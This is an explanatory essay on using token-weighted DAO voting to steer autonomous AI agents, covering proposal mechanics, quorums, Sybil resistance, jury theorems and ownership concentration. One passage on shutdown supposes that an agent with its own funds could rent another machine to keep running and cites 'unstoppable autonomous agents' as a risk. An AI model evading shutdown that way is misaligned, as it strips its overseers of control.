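# Stake-weighted voting as a way to steer autonomous AI agents

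## How a token vote works and what it could decide for an AI agent

In stake-weighted voting, each member's number of votes depends on their stake, the crypto tokens they hold or lock up. It is the usual voting rule of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that keep their rules and funds in programs on a blockchain. DAO members have used it for about ten years to set fees and lending limits, spend a common treasury and upgrade software. Some projects now use it, or say they do, to direct AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without asking anyone to approve each one.

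### The life of a proposal

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding an entry only when they agree on it. Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts many DAOs, also stores and runs programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money, and it does what its code specifies whenever someone sends it a valid instruction. A token is a unit that a smart contract tracks by recording how many each address holds. Owners can trade tokens, and some tokens give their owners votes.

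A token vote is most like a shareholder vote at a public company, with tokens in place of shares, a comparison Weiss (2026) draws in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*. But shareholders generally vote at an annual meeting, and the proposals they sponsor themselves usually do not bind the board, as Han, Lee and Li (2025) point out in *A Review of DAO Governance*. Most DAOs have no board or annual meeting. Their members propose and vote on measures year-round, and some of the results bind everyone automatically.

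Suppose a DAO with ten million tokens runs an AI agent that awards small grants to volunteers who maintain free software. A smart contract caps the agent's spending at $20,000 a month, and one member, Mara, wants to raise the cap to $50,000. She first posts a draft proposal on the group's online forum for other members to comment on, a stage called a temperature check. DAOs often don't require members to change their drafts in response to comments.

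Mara may need a minimum number of votes to open a formal vote. Uniswap, a large token exchange, sets this threshold at 2.5 million of its UNI tokens, and Bancor, a smaller one, sets it at 25,000 of its own. In Mara's group the threshold is 100,000, and she owns 40,000 tokens. Tomas, who owns 70,000 and has no time for the forum, makes her his delegate. He keeps his tokens and can sell them when he likes, but she casts their votes. Mara now has a voting weight of 110,000.

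Her formal proposal contains a description in ordinary language and a series of exact operations, the two parts listed in OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the manual for a widely used set of voting contracts. Each operation specifies the address of a contract, a sum to send and an encoded instruction. Members read the description, but the contract runs the operations and cannot check that the two match, so somebody has to read the code before the vote.

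In OpenZeppelin's contracts, a group can set a delay between a proposal's submission and the start of voting, during which members can buy tokens or delegate their votes. When the delay ends, the contract takes a snapshot of token balances, which fixes each member's voting weight. Other DAOs take the snapshot as soon as a member creates the proposal, which Han and colleagues describe as typical. In both cases, the snapshot prevents a holder from voting and then passing the same tokens to a friend to vote with again. But a member who sells every token an hour after the snapshot keeps their full voting weight, even though they no longer have money at stake in the result.

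Members then have a fixed period, say a week, to vote For, Against or Abstain. On most blockchains anyone can watch the votes arrive, so a large holder can wait until the last minutes, see how many votes the result needs, and cast them. OpenZeppelin offers an optional module that keeps voting open for a minimum time after the count reaches the quorum, the number of votes required for a valid result. The module protects against a large late vote only if the quorum hasn't already been reached.

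Mara's proposal ends with 450,000 votes For, 380,000 Against and 30,000 Abstain. To pass, it needs more For votes than Against votes, and it must reach the quorum, which in this group is 400,000 votes, or 4% of all tokens. Some groups count only For votes towards the quorum, while others also count abstentions. The proposal passes under either rule, even though the holders of more than 90% of tokens did not vote. If Tomas had kept his 70,000 votes and cast them against the proposal, it would have lost by 380,000 to 450,000.

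Groups set very different quorums. Bancor's rules require 20% on some questions and 35% on others. MakerDAO, a lending organisation, has required none, on the theory that this gives every holder a reason to pay attention. A high quorum can leave a group unable to decide anything, while a low one lets a small minority decide for the rest. Abracadabra, the project behind a failed dollar-pegged token, ran into the first problem when it tried to shut down. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that its DAO passed the proposal to wind down on the second attempt, in October 2026, after reducing the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. A quorum doesn't protect absent members if it can be lowered whenever it blocks a decision.

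Mara's proposal has passed, and in most DAOs of this kind it now enters a timelock, an enforced delay before execution. In OpenZeppelin's design, the timelock contract itself holds the group's assets, so no proposal can spend them before the delay ends. Han and colleagues report that the delay usually lasts up to several days, or a week or longer for changes to core contracts. This gives developers time to deal with a malicious proposal, if necessary by annulling the vote. After the delay, anyone can send the instruction to execute the proposal, unless the group has added a restriction. Once someone does, the agent's cap becomes $50,000.

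### Votes that a team has to carry out

Mara's vote took place on-chain, meaning that the blockchain recorded every ballot and a smart contract checked the result and applied it. Each ballot was also a transaction with a fee. Han and colleagues cite an estimate of about $10 for the average fee on Ethereum in 2021, which is a lot to pay to vote on a minor matter. Newer networks built on top of Ethereum have made fees much lower, but many groups had already moved their votes off-chain. In an off-chain vote, members sign a message with their digital wallets for free, and a website counts the messages. The dominant site, confusingly also called Snapshot, serves 96% of DAOs by one 2024 count.

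An off-chain result generally changes nothing by itself. For small matters, members trust the core team of developers to act on it. For larger ones, many groups use a multisig, a shared account that releases money or changes a contract only when several people sign with separate keys, say three out of five. If Mara's group had voted off-chain, three of the five keyholders would have had to sign for the new cap, and they could have declined. Han and colleagues describe this power to decline as an emergency measure against malicious proposals, but keyholders can also use it to block any proposal they dislike.

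Some groups use both methods in turn. The Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, does this in four steps. A proposer can start by raising a general question on the forum. The proposer then writes a draft on GitHub, a site for shared code. A paid contributor checks the draft and schedules an off-chain vote. The proposer submits the executable version for a second, on-chain vote only if the first succeeds.

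Other decisions never come to a vote. The company Uniswap Labs did most of the development of two major updates to the Uniswap exchange, which the Uniswap DAO neither proposed nor voted on. The list of proposals that token holders passed is therefore not enough to show what they control.

### What a vote could fix for an agent

The grant agent's spending cap was an easy case because it was a number in a smart contract. Most of what determines an AI agent's behavior is outside any such contract. An agent is usually built around a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. Software around the model lets it browse the web, write and run code, send messages and make payments, then check the outcome and choose a next step.

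One approval can therefore set off a long series of actions. *Agency by design*, an essay from Andreessen Horowitz's crypto investment arm, a16z crypto, warns that an individual user's single click may start a workflow the user did not fully intend, and that the agent may come with preset permissions and logic the user never chose. A group of token holders would face both problems.

To steer an agent is to set or change its goals, instructions, training signal, resources or permissions. A vote might fix any of six things:

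- The agent's written instructions, the text in ordinary language that the model receives along with each task. Mara's group could vote to have the agent prefer security repairs to new features.
- The feedback that shapes its training. Developers can score a model's outputs and train it to produce more of what scored well, and token holders could supply the scores.
- The choice of model. Two models can behave quite differently under the same instructions.
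- The budget, both the money the agent may spend and the computing time it may use.
- The permissions: which tools, accounts and contracts the agent may use, and which steps need a person's consent.
- Whether the agent keeps running at all.

A smart contract can enforce only part of this list. It can block payments above the cap and reject instructions from an agent that lacks permission to use it. The written instructions, the training and the model are normally controlled from ordinary computers, so a vote to change them is only a request to whoever has the password. A contract can also enforce only part of a shutdown. The DAO can stop funding the agent at once, but stopping the program requires access to the machine it runs on, and an agent with its own money might be able to rent another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to combine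 the two technologies, lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of doing so.

Allen and colleagues conclude that mainstream AI developers have not yet adopted decentralised governance to any real extent. A few crypto projects, among them the AI artist Botto and the agent-building toolkit ElizaOS, say that token holders help direct their agents. Most of the evidence about token voting comes from DAOs that run exchanges, lenders and similar services. Findings about weaknesses in the voting itself, such as bought votes or absent voters, are fairly safe to apply to agents, since those weaknesses do not depend on what the proposal is about. Findings about execution are much less safe to apply.

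### From The DAO to the dispute of June 2026

The first well-known organisation of this kind was The DAO, which opened on Ethereum on 30 April 2016 as an investment fund without managers. Contractors would propose projects, volunteer curators would check the contractors' identities and the projects' legality, and token holders would vote on which to finance. In theory, owners who made the decisions themselves would not need to worry about self-serving managers. Within about three weeks, more than 11,000 investors had put in over $150 million worth of Ether, Ethereum's currency.

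Researchers warned of security flaws in The DAO's code in May. Programmers had proposed fixes by 14 June, but members had not yet approved them when, on 17 June, an attacker used one of the flaws to withdraw funds repeatedly. The attacker took 3.6 million Ether, about a third of The DAO's funds and worth around $50 million at the time. No vote inside The DAO authorised or reversed the withdrawals. The contract's terms prevented the money from being moved for 28 days, and on 20 July most of the Ethereum community switched to an altered version of the ledger that let investors reclaim their funds. Those who objected kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. The DAO counted votes correctly, but this did not protect investors from a flaw elsewhere in the code, and they recovered their funds only because people acted outside the organisation's own rules.

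The model came back in 2020. That September, Uniswap gave its new voting tokens to more than 250,000 addresses that had used the exchange, and other services did much the same. In *Investing in Syndicate*, Yahya (2021) announced that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a company that makes tools for DAOs, and endorsed its founders' vision that most economic coordination between people would eventually happen through them.

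By 2026 several prominent people had become less enthusiastic about token voting. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that in January Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called voting by token holders inefficient and open to capture, and asked for "different and better" designs. In June Ali Yahya, then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, wrote that the industry had relearned over the previous ten years that "direct democracy is a bad idea". Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, replied that five years of experiments had shown that governance happens almost everywhere except on the blockchain. Simon Hudson, whose project is Botto, told Weiss that DAOs were "certainly not" dead, but conceded that they had burned a lot of people.

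These are the opinions of people with money or reputations in the field, and none of them offered data. Buterin objects to any voting by token holders. Yahya, in Coinlive's second-hand summary, objects that ordinary users do not want to spend time deciding on risk settings and software upgrades, and says the earlier DAOs may have come too soon. Yahya suggested elected representatives, two-chamber structures, and AI agents that would take over the governance work people avoid. All three could leave votes proportional to tokens. The last would also have agents do the governing, whereas Botto's supporters want token holders to govern an agent.

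Anyone who proposes to put an AI agent under a token vote must answer two questions. The first is whether the method is robust, meaning that it is costly to capture and that someone or something carries out the voters' decisions. The second is whether it is legitimate, meaning that the people subject to those decisions have good reason to accept them even when the vote goes against them. Some of those people may own no tokens. For example, a volunteer whose application the grant agent turns down has something to gain or lose from the agent's instructions, whether or not the volunteer holds tokens.

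## The argument for giving votes to those who hold tokens

Much of the public case for token voting comes from investors in crypto projects, each usually arguing one part of it. In *AI Models with Taste* (2024), the crypto investment firm Variant argues that a community of "tastemakers" should train AI systems that produce art and entertainment, and that part-ownership would give them "an incentive to participate authentically". Its main example is Botto, an AI artist whose token holders vote on its images. Variant discloses that it is an investor in Botto. Chris Dixon, the founder of a16z crypto, has a broader political aim. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, describes it as "democratizing ownership", so that users gain power over the internet that a few large companies now hold. Dixon's firm also makes money if such projects succeed.

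Put together in its strongest form, the argument for steering an AI agent by token vote has seven premises:

1. Voting by tokens stops one person from posing as many voters.
2. Token holders lose money if the agent does badly, so they will choose well.
3. Ownership is spread widely enough that no small group decides alone.
4. Enough holders vote, or appoint delegates who do.
5. Nobody can capture the votes cheaply.
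6. The results bind the agent.
7. Token holders are entitled to decide.

If all seven premises are true, a token vote is both robust and legitimate. The first six concern robustness, and the seventh concerns legitimacy. They don't have to be perfectly true, but an advocate needs all of them. For example, a well-attended vote among thousands of owners achieves nothing if the agent's operator ignores it. Premises 1 and 2 come first because they contain the reasons for counting tokens rather than giving each member one vote. Later sections test premises 3 to 7.

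### Why fake accounts gain nothing

If a group gives each account one vote, anyone can get more votes by opening more accounts. A new blockchain address is free and requires no name. Computer scientists call the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, the term used in Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*. The paper is about networks of computers, but its result also applies to online voters because it concerns what strangers can prove to each other at a distance.

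Without a trusted authority to check identities, two strangers can show that they are different people only by doing something one person could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the same minute. Someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as ten people. If the group tests newcomers one after another, one person can pass as any number of people by reusing the same machine. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, since enough fake members can vouch for more fakes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority it is always possible for one person to pose as many, except under unrealistic conditions.

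Token voting avoids the problem because it counts tokens rather than people. A holder who spreads 1,000 tokens over 1,000 addresses still has 1,000 votes. If votes depend only on balances, strict proportion is the only rule that rewards neither splitting a holding nor pooling it, because one address with 1,000 tokens must have as many votes as 1,000 addresses with one token each. Quadratic voting, which Allen and colleagues list among the alternatives that DAOs have explored, rewards splitting. It makes votes proportional to the square root of tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes in one address and 10,000 votes in 10,000 addresses. A group that uses it therefore has to check identities.

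Premise 1 therefore holds for the vote count. Fake accounts can still mislead people, since one holder with fifty addresses can look like fifty supporters. They can also distort the initial distribution of tokens, because a person with twenty addresses may collect twenty shares when a project gives tokens away by address.

A drawback of this protection is that people with more tokens get more votes. Advocates can fairly reply that Douceur's puzzle tests have a similar effect, because they let people maintain identities in proportion to their computing power. But immunity to fake accounts is no evidence that large holders judge well, and the argument relies on premise 2 for that claim.

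### What the comparison with shareholders supports

The usual support for premise 2 is an argument about companies. In *Voting in Corporate Law*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1983) argued that shareholders should have the votes because they are the residual claimants, the people who receive whatever remains after the company has paid its lenders, suppliers and staff. Because shareholders gain from each extra dollar of profit and bear each extra dollar of loss, they have the right incentives to decide matters of judgement, if "collective choice problems" are set aside. That proviso is a large concession, because an owner with few shares has little reason to study a question that others will decide. A related argument is that people who put more capital at risk should have more say.

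*One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (Grossman and Hart, 1987) gives a different reason for keeping votes in proportion to ownership: it makes harmful takeovers expensive. In the paper's example, a company is worth 100 under its present managers but would be worth only 3 under a certain buyer, who would also get a private benefit of 1 from control. With one vote per share, the buyer needs half the shares. These would be worth 1.5 after the takeover, so even counting the private benefit, the buyer can offer at most 2.5 for shares that are now worth 50, and the owners refuse.

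Now suppose the company has a special class of shares with all the votes but only 1% of the income. That class is worth 1 under the present managers. The buyer offers 1.01 for it and gets 1.03, which is the private benefit of 1 plus 1% of a company worth 3. The takeover succeeds, the buyer gains 0.02, and the company loses 97% of its value.

The case for proportional votes depends on each vote carrying a matching claim on income. Some tokens entitle their owners to a share of a project's revenue, but others give them only votes and the hope of selling at a higher price. Grossman and Hart note that owners of votes without dividends would sell them at any positive price unless a rival bidder also wanted the private benefits of control. Separating votes from ownership creates the same weakness even when the tokens pay income.

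The principle is also less settled for companies than the comparison suggests. *The One Share – One Vote Debate* (Burkart and Lee, 2007) cites a count in which 35% of the 300 largest European companies departed from the principle in 2005. It points out that lenders and employees can bear residual losses too, when contracts do not fully protect them. Lenders gain some control if a company defaults, and some countries require employee representatives on the board. In private equity funds, the general partners make the decisions, while the limited partners supply money and have no vote.

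Even where companies follow the principle, shareholders rely on protections that most DAOs lack. Grossman and Hart's result favours one vote per share when the private benefits of control are small, which they say is usually the case because of two legal protections. Managers have a fiduciary duty to put the company's interests before their own, and minority shareholders have an appraisal remedy, which lets them demand a fair price for their shares. Most DAOs have no managers or board to owe such a duty, and Han and colleagues found no regulatory framework for DAO proposals. Under the US company rules they describe, a shareholder must have owned shares for one to three years, depending on their value, to sponsor a proposal, and must keep them until after the meeting. The sponsor of a DAO proposal can often sell their tokens right after the snapshot.

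Anyone can usually see the running totals of a DAO vote, whereas shareholders learn the result only after the meeting. But a token holder's address has no name attached, so members may not find out that the holder who proposes a payment also owns the firm that will receive it.

Shareholders also decide much less than token holders would. *The Mythical Benefits of Shareholder Control*, an article from the Cato Institute, explains that under the default rules of US corporate law, shareholders can only elect directors and veto fundamental changes, such as mergers, that the directors propose. The comparison with companies is therefore a reasonable argument for letting investors choose who runs a business, with courts available if those people abuse their position, but a much weaker one for letting investors write an AI agent's instructions.

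### When money at risk restrains a voter

Premise 2 is true only if holders want a good result and can recognise which option will produce it. Whether they want it depends on what else they could gain. Suppose the ten million tokens in Mara's group trade at $1 each, and one holder owns a software company and 500,000 tokens, which carry more votes than Mara needed to win. The holder proposes an instruction that would lead the grant agent to favour the company's projects, bringing in $300,000 a year, half of what the agent can now spend. If the change makes the token's price fall by 20%, the holder loses $100,000 but is still $200,000 ahead after a year, while the other holders together lose $1.9 million.

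A holder with six million tokens would lose $1.2 million from the same proposal and have no reason to make it. Han, Lee and Li, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, modelled this kind of conflict and tested the model on data from 570 DAOs from 2020 to 2024. The assets that users deposited grew most slowly when a large holder had an intermediate share of the tokens. Such a holder can win votes without buying many more tokens, but owns too few to bear most of the damage.

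They also found that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs that rewarded members for locking up their tokens. This fits the idea that people act with more restraint when their money is at risk and they cannot leave quickly. But many of these schemes also pay higher returns to members who lock up tokens, and those returns alone could attract deposits.

A holder who wants the right result still has to work out what it is. Someone who bets badly on an outcome loses money to someone who bets well, but when a token's price falls, every holder loses the same amount per token, however they voted. Careless voters therefore do not gradually lose their votes to careful ones, unless the careful ones are also better traders.

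In *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, Tsoukalas and Falk (2019) examined mathematically whether ownership leads to better votes. In their model, each token holder receives a private, somewhat unreliable clue about a product's quality and then rates the product. The platform averages the ratings, weighting each by the holder's tokens, and the tokens become more valuable the closer the average comes to the true quality.

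If holders are equally well informed and report their estimates honestly, equal weights are more accurate than token weights, and the advantage grows as holdings become more unequal. Tsoukalas and Falk also considered a case with two holders, one better informed than the other. Token weighting was more accurate only when the better-informed holder owned between half and about 90% of the tokens. This range covers about 40% of the possible splits, and token weighting's advantage within it was generally smaller than its disadvantage outside it.

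If all voters are fully strategic, they can correct the error. A well-informed holder with few tokens submits an exaggerated rating to make up for their small weight, and the average rating becomes as accurate as the holders' combined information allows. Giving every holder equal weight would then work just as well.

In the model, people with more tokens generally work harder to inform themselves, as advocates claim. But they do so because they gain more from an accurate result, and they would make the same effort if every holder had an equal vote.

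Tsoukalas and Falk caution that their model suits estimates on a scale better than yes-or-no decisions. In a yes-or-no vote, a small holder who knows the subject well cannot make up for having few tokens by exaggerating. The model is closer to a system in which holders score an agent's outputs than to Mara's vote on a spending cap. Bittensor, a network of computers that train AI models, already uses token-weighted votes to distribute rewards, according to Allen and colleagues.

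### How much weight competence deserves

An older and simpler theory covers yes-or-no decisions. The French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern statement. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member judges independently with the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is more often wrong than right, a larger group does worse.

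Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), considered members who have the same goal but differ in ability. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, credits them, along with Shapley and Grofman (1984), with showing how much say each member should have. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is

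log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The formula follows from how evidence combines. A voter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to support an option when it is correct as when it is wrong, so that voter's support should multiply the odds that the option is correct by 0.9/0.1, or nine. The effects of independent votes multiply. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the group can give each person a fixed number of votes and add them up.

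A voter who is right 90% of the time has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.197. A voter who is right 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, whose logarithm is about 0.405. The first voter therefore deserves about 5.4 times the weight of the second, regardless of what either owns. Five of the weaker voters, all in agreement, should still lose to the stronger one, since their combined odds are 1.5^5, or about 7.6, less than the stronger voter's 9. A sixth raises the odds to about 11.4, so the group should then follow them. A voter who does no better than a coin toss should have no weight.

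Token holdings can differ far more than this. The software company's owner has 500 times as many votes as a member with 1,000 tokens. If the smaller holder is right 60% of the time, even someone who is wrong only once in 10,000 decisions deserves 23 times the weight. A ratio of 500 to 1 can be correct only if the smaller holder is barely better than a coin toss. It would be roughly right for voters with accuracies of 90% and 50.1%.

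Advocates could reply that nobody knows each voter's competence, whereas anyone can look up a token balance. The theorem does assume that the group knows each voter's competence, and Berend and Sapir's *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* calls this assumption "very restrictive". But a balance is a useful substitute only if it tends to rise with competence, and nothing about how people acquire tokens ensures that. Past performance is a more direct guide. *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain* (2019) applies the formula to validators, the computers that confirm new entries on some blockchains. Raising a validator's accuracy from 90% to 99% increases its weight from about 2.2 to 4.6.

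*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction markets with polls as ways of combining people's forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade on what they expect to happen, and the price serves as the forecast. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of polled forecasts. But polls of forecasters working in teams did better than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to people with good records, favoured recent forecasts and corrected for over- or underconfidence. The result gives some support to markets as a source of information, though a market price is not a vote. It also counts against the idea that trading is the best way to decide whose judgement counts.

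Large holders could also choose to cast only some of their votes. Strnad, a law professor at Stanford, finds that this partial abstention compares well with several ways of delegating votes. A large holder who knew little about an agent's training could cast only as many votes as their knowledge justified. But Strnad's analysis assumes that voters can judge their own accuracy exactly and that they all want the correct answer to win. The second assumption doesn't hold for a holder who wants to use the vote to enrich a company.

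The theorem also requires voters to judge independently, which token voting makes difficult. By default, the voting site Snapshot displays the proposal's author, each vote and the running total. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) examines 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on the site from 2020 to 2023. Options that the proposal's author voted for received a vote share 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options.

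Part of that gap comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, the gap was 45.6 points with the author's votes and 29.7 without them. The gap was smaller in the largest financial DAOs, at 27 to 33 points with the author's votes included. These associations don't prove that people copied the author. Members may have discussed and improved proposals beforehand, so that most that reached a vote deserved support. But if voters did follow the author, even for the good reason that the author knew more, a hundred such votes provide little more evidence than one.

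Hiding the votes would only partly help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes even when they never see each other's ballots. Holders who all judge a new model from its developer's demonstration would have this problem.

### A rising token is not a well-behaved agent

The theorem also requires that there be a correct option and that all the voters want it to win. For what Strnad calls economic DAOs, the right decision is arguably the one that maximises the token's market price. This gives holders a common goal and a way to measure success. But premise 2 is about whether the agent does well, and a token's price can rise while its agent behaves badly.

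Mara's group might instruct the agent to favour projects that advertise the token over projects that repair security flaws. The token's price could rise within days, but the harm would come later and fall mainly on people who use the neglected software, many of whom own no tokens. Good conduct can also lower the price, for example if the agent turns down a profitable but misleading promotion.

A token's price reflects its agent's conduct when outsiders can see that the agent has behaved badly and can make its owners lose money for it before they sell. That is plausible for an exchange that loses its customers' money, because the customers will notice and leave, but less plausible for a grant agent that overlooks the best applications without anyone noticing. Tsoukalas and Falk leave this difficulty out of their model, where accuracy determines the token's value and there are no speculators.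 Their doubts about token weighting therefore arise even when the market rewards good judgement.

For some agents, there may be no correct option. Variant concedes that with AI systems that depend on taste, its main example being Botto, "there's no obvious answer or output". Variant says that the week's most popular piece goes to auction and the participants receive payment, so Botto's voters could try to pick the image that will sell for the most, and the auction would show how well they had predicted what buyers want. If they instead vote for what they like, they cannot be right or wrong in the sense that the jury theorem requires. Premise 2 then gives no reason to prefer their taste to anyone else's, and the case for letting them choose has to rest on premise 7, that the decision is theirs to make.

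## Concentrated ownership and who can change a result

Premise 3 of the argument for token voting is that no small group owns enough tokens to decide alone. A list of balances is not enough to test this, because a holder's share of the tokens can differ greatly from how often that holder's votes change the result.

### Voting weight and voting power

Suppose three people hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The largest holder can pass it with help from either of the others, but those two can't pass it alone because they have only 50 votes between them. The holder of 49 can therefore change the result less often than the holder of 50, despite having only one vote fewer, and no more often than the holder of 1.

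The Banzhaf index measures this. To calculate it, one lists every combination of voters that can pass a proposal and counts the members each combination cannot do without. Here the winning combinations are 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three people together. The largest holder is indispensable to all three combinations, while each of the others is indispensable only when paired with the largest holder alone. The largest holder therefore has three of the five indispensable positions, or 60%, and the others have one each, or 20%. These percentages are the holders' voting power, meaning how often their votes can change the result, while their voting weights are still 50, 49 and 1.

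A single token can be worth a great deal in such a group. If the largest holder buys the third person's token, they have 51 votes, and the other 49 can no longer affect any result. If the holder of 49 buys it instead, the two holders have 50 votes each, and neither can pass a proposal without the other.

A related measure, the Shapley value, is how often a voter completes the majority across every order in which voters could join a proposal. In the example, the values are 67%, 17% and 17%. Motepalli and Jacobsen (2025), in *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus*, apply the measure to the computers that confirm entries on ten blockchains.

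Both measures treat every combination or order of voters as equally likely. Real holders may be business partners or rivals, so the measures describe what the rules allow rather than how a particular group behaves. They also assume that everyone votes. In Mara's group, where most members didn't vote, the software company's owner could have decided the vote on the spending cap with only 5% of the tokens. A holder with enough tokens to sway results alone, or nearly alone, is called a whale.

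### Three measures of concentration

Most studies of token ownership report simpler figures. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder out of many has everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which regulators use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squares of the holders' shares. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who could decide a vote together, usually because they hold more than half of the tokens.

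For the holders of 50, 49 and 1, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.2401 + 0.0001, or about 0.49, close to the 0.5 that two equal holders would give. The Nakamoto coefficient is 2. The Gini coefficient is only 0.33, which suggests a fairly equal group even though the holder of 50 can veto everything.

The Gini coefficient also ignores the size of the group. Motepalli and Jacobsen point out that a system with a single member scores 0, which means perfect equality. But giving a few tokens each to 100,000 newcomers pushes a project's score towards 1, even if the number of large holders stays the same.

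The Nakamoto coefficient depends on whether the holders want to pass a change or block one. On the blockchains that Motepalli and Jacobsen examine, approving an entry takes two-thirds of the total weight, so holders with a little over one-third can stop the process. If a DAO requires a two-thirds majority to change its agent's instructions, a smaller group would likewise be able to block a change than to pass one.

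All three measures normally treat each address as a separate, independent holder. Someone with 51% of the tokens can spread them over hundreds of addresses to make ownership look dispersed. Different owners can also vote together because they have the same investors, follow the same leader or stand to gain from the same decision, and a list of balances doesn't show this either.

### Counting blocs instead of addresses

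Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, propose a measure that treats people with closely aligned interests as one voter. In theory, they define a bloc by what its members would gain or lose from each result. Nobody can observe those gains and losses directly, so in practice they use voting records:

1. Record how each holder voted on a series of proposals, including those on which the holder did not vote.
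2. Sort holders with similar records into blocs.
3. Add up the tokens in each bloc.
4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the tokens are spread over the blocs.

The simplest version, min-entropy, depends only on the largest bloc's share of the tokens, *s*:

−log₂ *s*.

The score is 0 if one bloc has all the tokens, 1 if the largest bloc has half, and 2 if it has a quarter. Suppose three holders have 50, 49 and 1 of 100 tokens. If the two largest holders always vote alike, their bloc has 99% of the tokens and the score is about 0.01. Treating the three holders separately would give a score of 1.

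Fábrega and colleagues prove that splitting tokens among several addresses leaves the theoretical measure unchanged, because the addresses share an owner and therefore the same interests. The practical version is easier to manipulate, because an owner could disguise the connection by voting differently from a few of the addresses. They also show that bundling several decisions into one vote reduces the score. If a single proposal gave an agent a new model, new instructions and a larger budget, holders who disagreed about the budget might all vote for the package.

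The measure was tested on Uniswap, which holds an off-chain vote on a proposal before the binding on-chain one. The first round is meant to build agreement, so a good measure should show more concentrated voting in the second. The average min-entropy did fall, from 0.78 to 0.66, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from about 58% of the tokens to 63%. Measures based on balances would have shown no difference if nobody had bought or sold tokens between the rounds.

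The comparison offers modest support because it covers one DAO and because on-chain votes carry a fee, so somewhat different people may have voted in each round. Agreement also doesn't prove control, since the first round may have removed bad proposals, leaving ones that members agree on. Fábrega and colleagues recognise this problem for proposals that nearly everyone should support, such as security repairs, and suggest giving those less weight or leaving them out.

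They then calculated the measure for 34 large DAOs, sorting voters into three blocs over successive windows of ten proposals. With three blocs, the largest has at least a third of the tokens, so min-entropy cannot exceed about 1.58. Their published summary gives these figures for seven of the DAOs:

| DAO | Field | Gini coefficient | Nakamoto coefficient | Average voting-bloc entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
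| Optimism | Infrastructure | 0.997 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Arbitrum | Infrastructure | 0.995 | 24 | 0.93 |
| Nouns DAO | DAO tools | 0.779 | 35 | 0.88 |
| Gitcoin | Funding | 0.994 | 16 | 0.85 |
| Uniswap | Finance | 0.999 | 28 | 0.74 |
| Decentraland | Gaming | 0.972 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Aave | Finance | 0.995 | 9 | 0.54 |

The older measures give conflicting rankings. Uniswap has the most unequal ownership by the Gini coefficient, but it takes 28 holders to form a majority there, compared with 6 at Decentraland, which has a lower Gini coefficient. Fábrega and colleagues caution that the entropy scores do not directly support comparisons between DAOs. A low score is also ambiguous within a single DAO, because members who rarely vote have similar records, and the largest bloc may be either a ruling faction or these inactive members.

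### Whales and small holders in 570 DAOs

Whether concentration does any harm is a separate question. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, the study that found the slowest growth where a large holder had an intermediate share of the tokens, explains the result with a model of when a whale would push through a harmful proposal. The whale buys just enough tokens to win and sells them afterwards. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so both are costly. The whale goes ahead only if

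*B* > *θPy* + extra trading costs,

where *B* is the private benefit, *P* is the value of a token before the proposal, *θ* is the fraction of that value the proposal destroys, and *y* is the number of tokens the whale had at the start. A larger *y* increases the loss but reduces the cost of trading. When trading is costly enough, the saving matters more at first, so the danger grows with the whale's holding before it falls.

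In the study's data on Snapshot votes, the three largest voters cast 68% of the votes on average. They cast at least 47.6% in three-quarters of the weekly observations, and 28 or fewer people took part in half of the observations. This is strong evidence against premise 3 for DAOs in general. The percentages are shares of votes cast rather than of all tokens, so they include the effect of low turnout.

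The assets users deposited grew more slowly where voting was more concentrated. The study reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the HHI, about 0.27, was associated with weekly growth 3.9 percentage points lower. That figure uses the slope at the lowest concentration, and the curve flattens as concentration rises. By the same estimates, an equal rise from the average HHI of 0.32 is associated with growth about 1.2 points lower, and above 0.67 further concentration is associated with faster growth.

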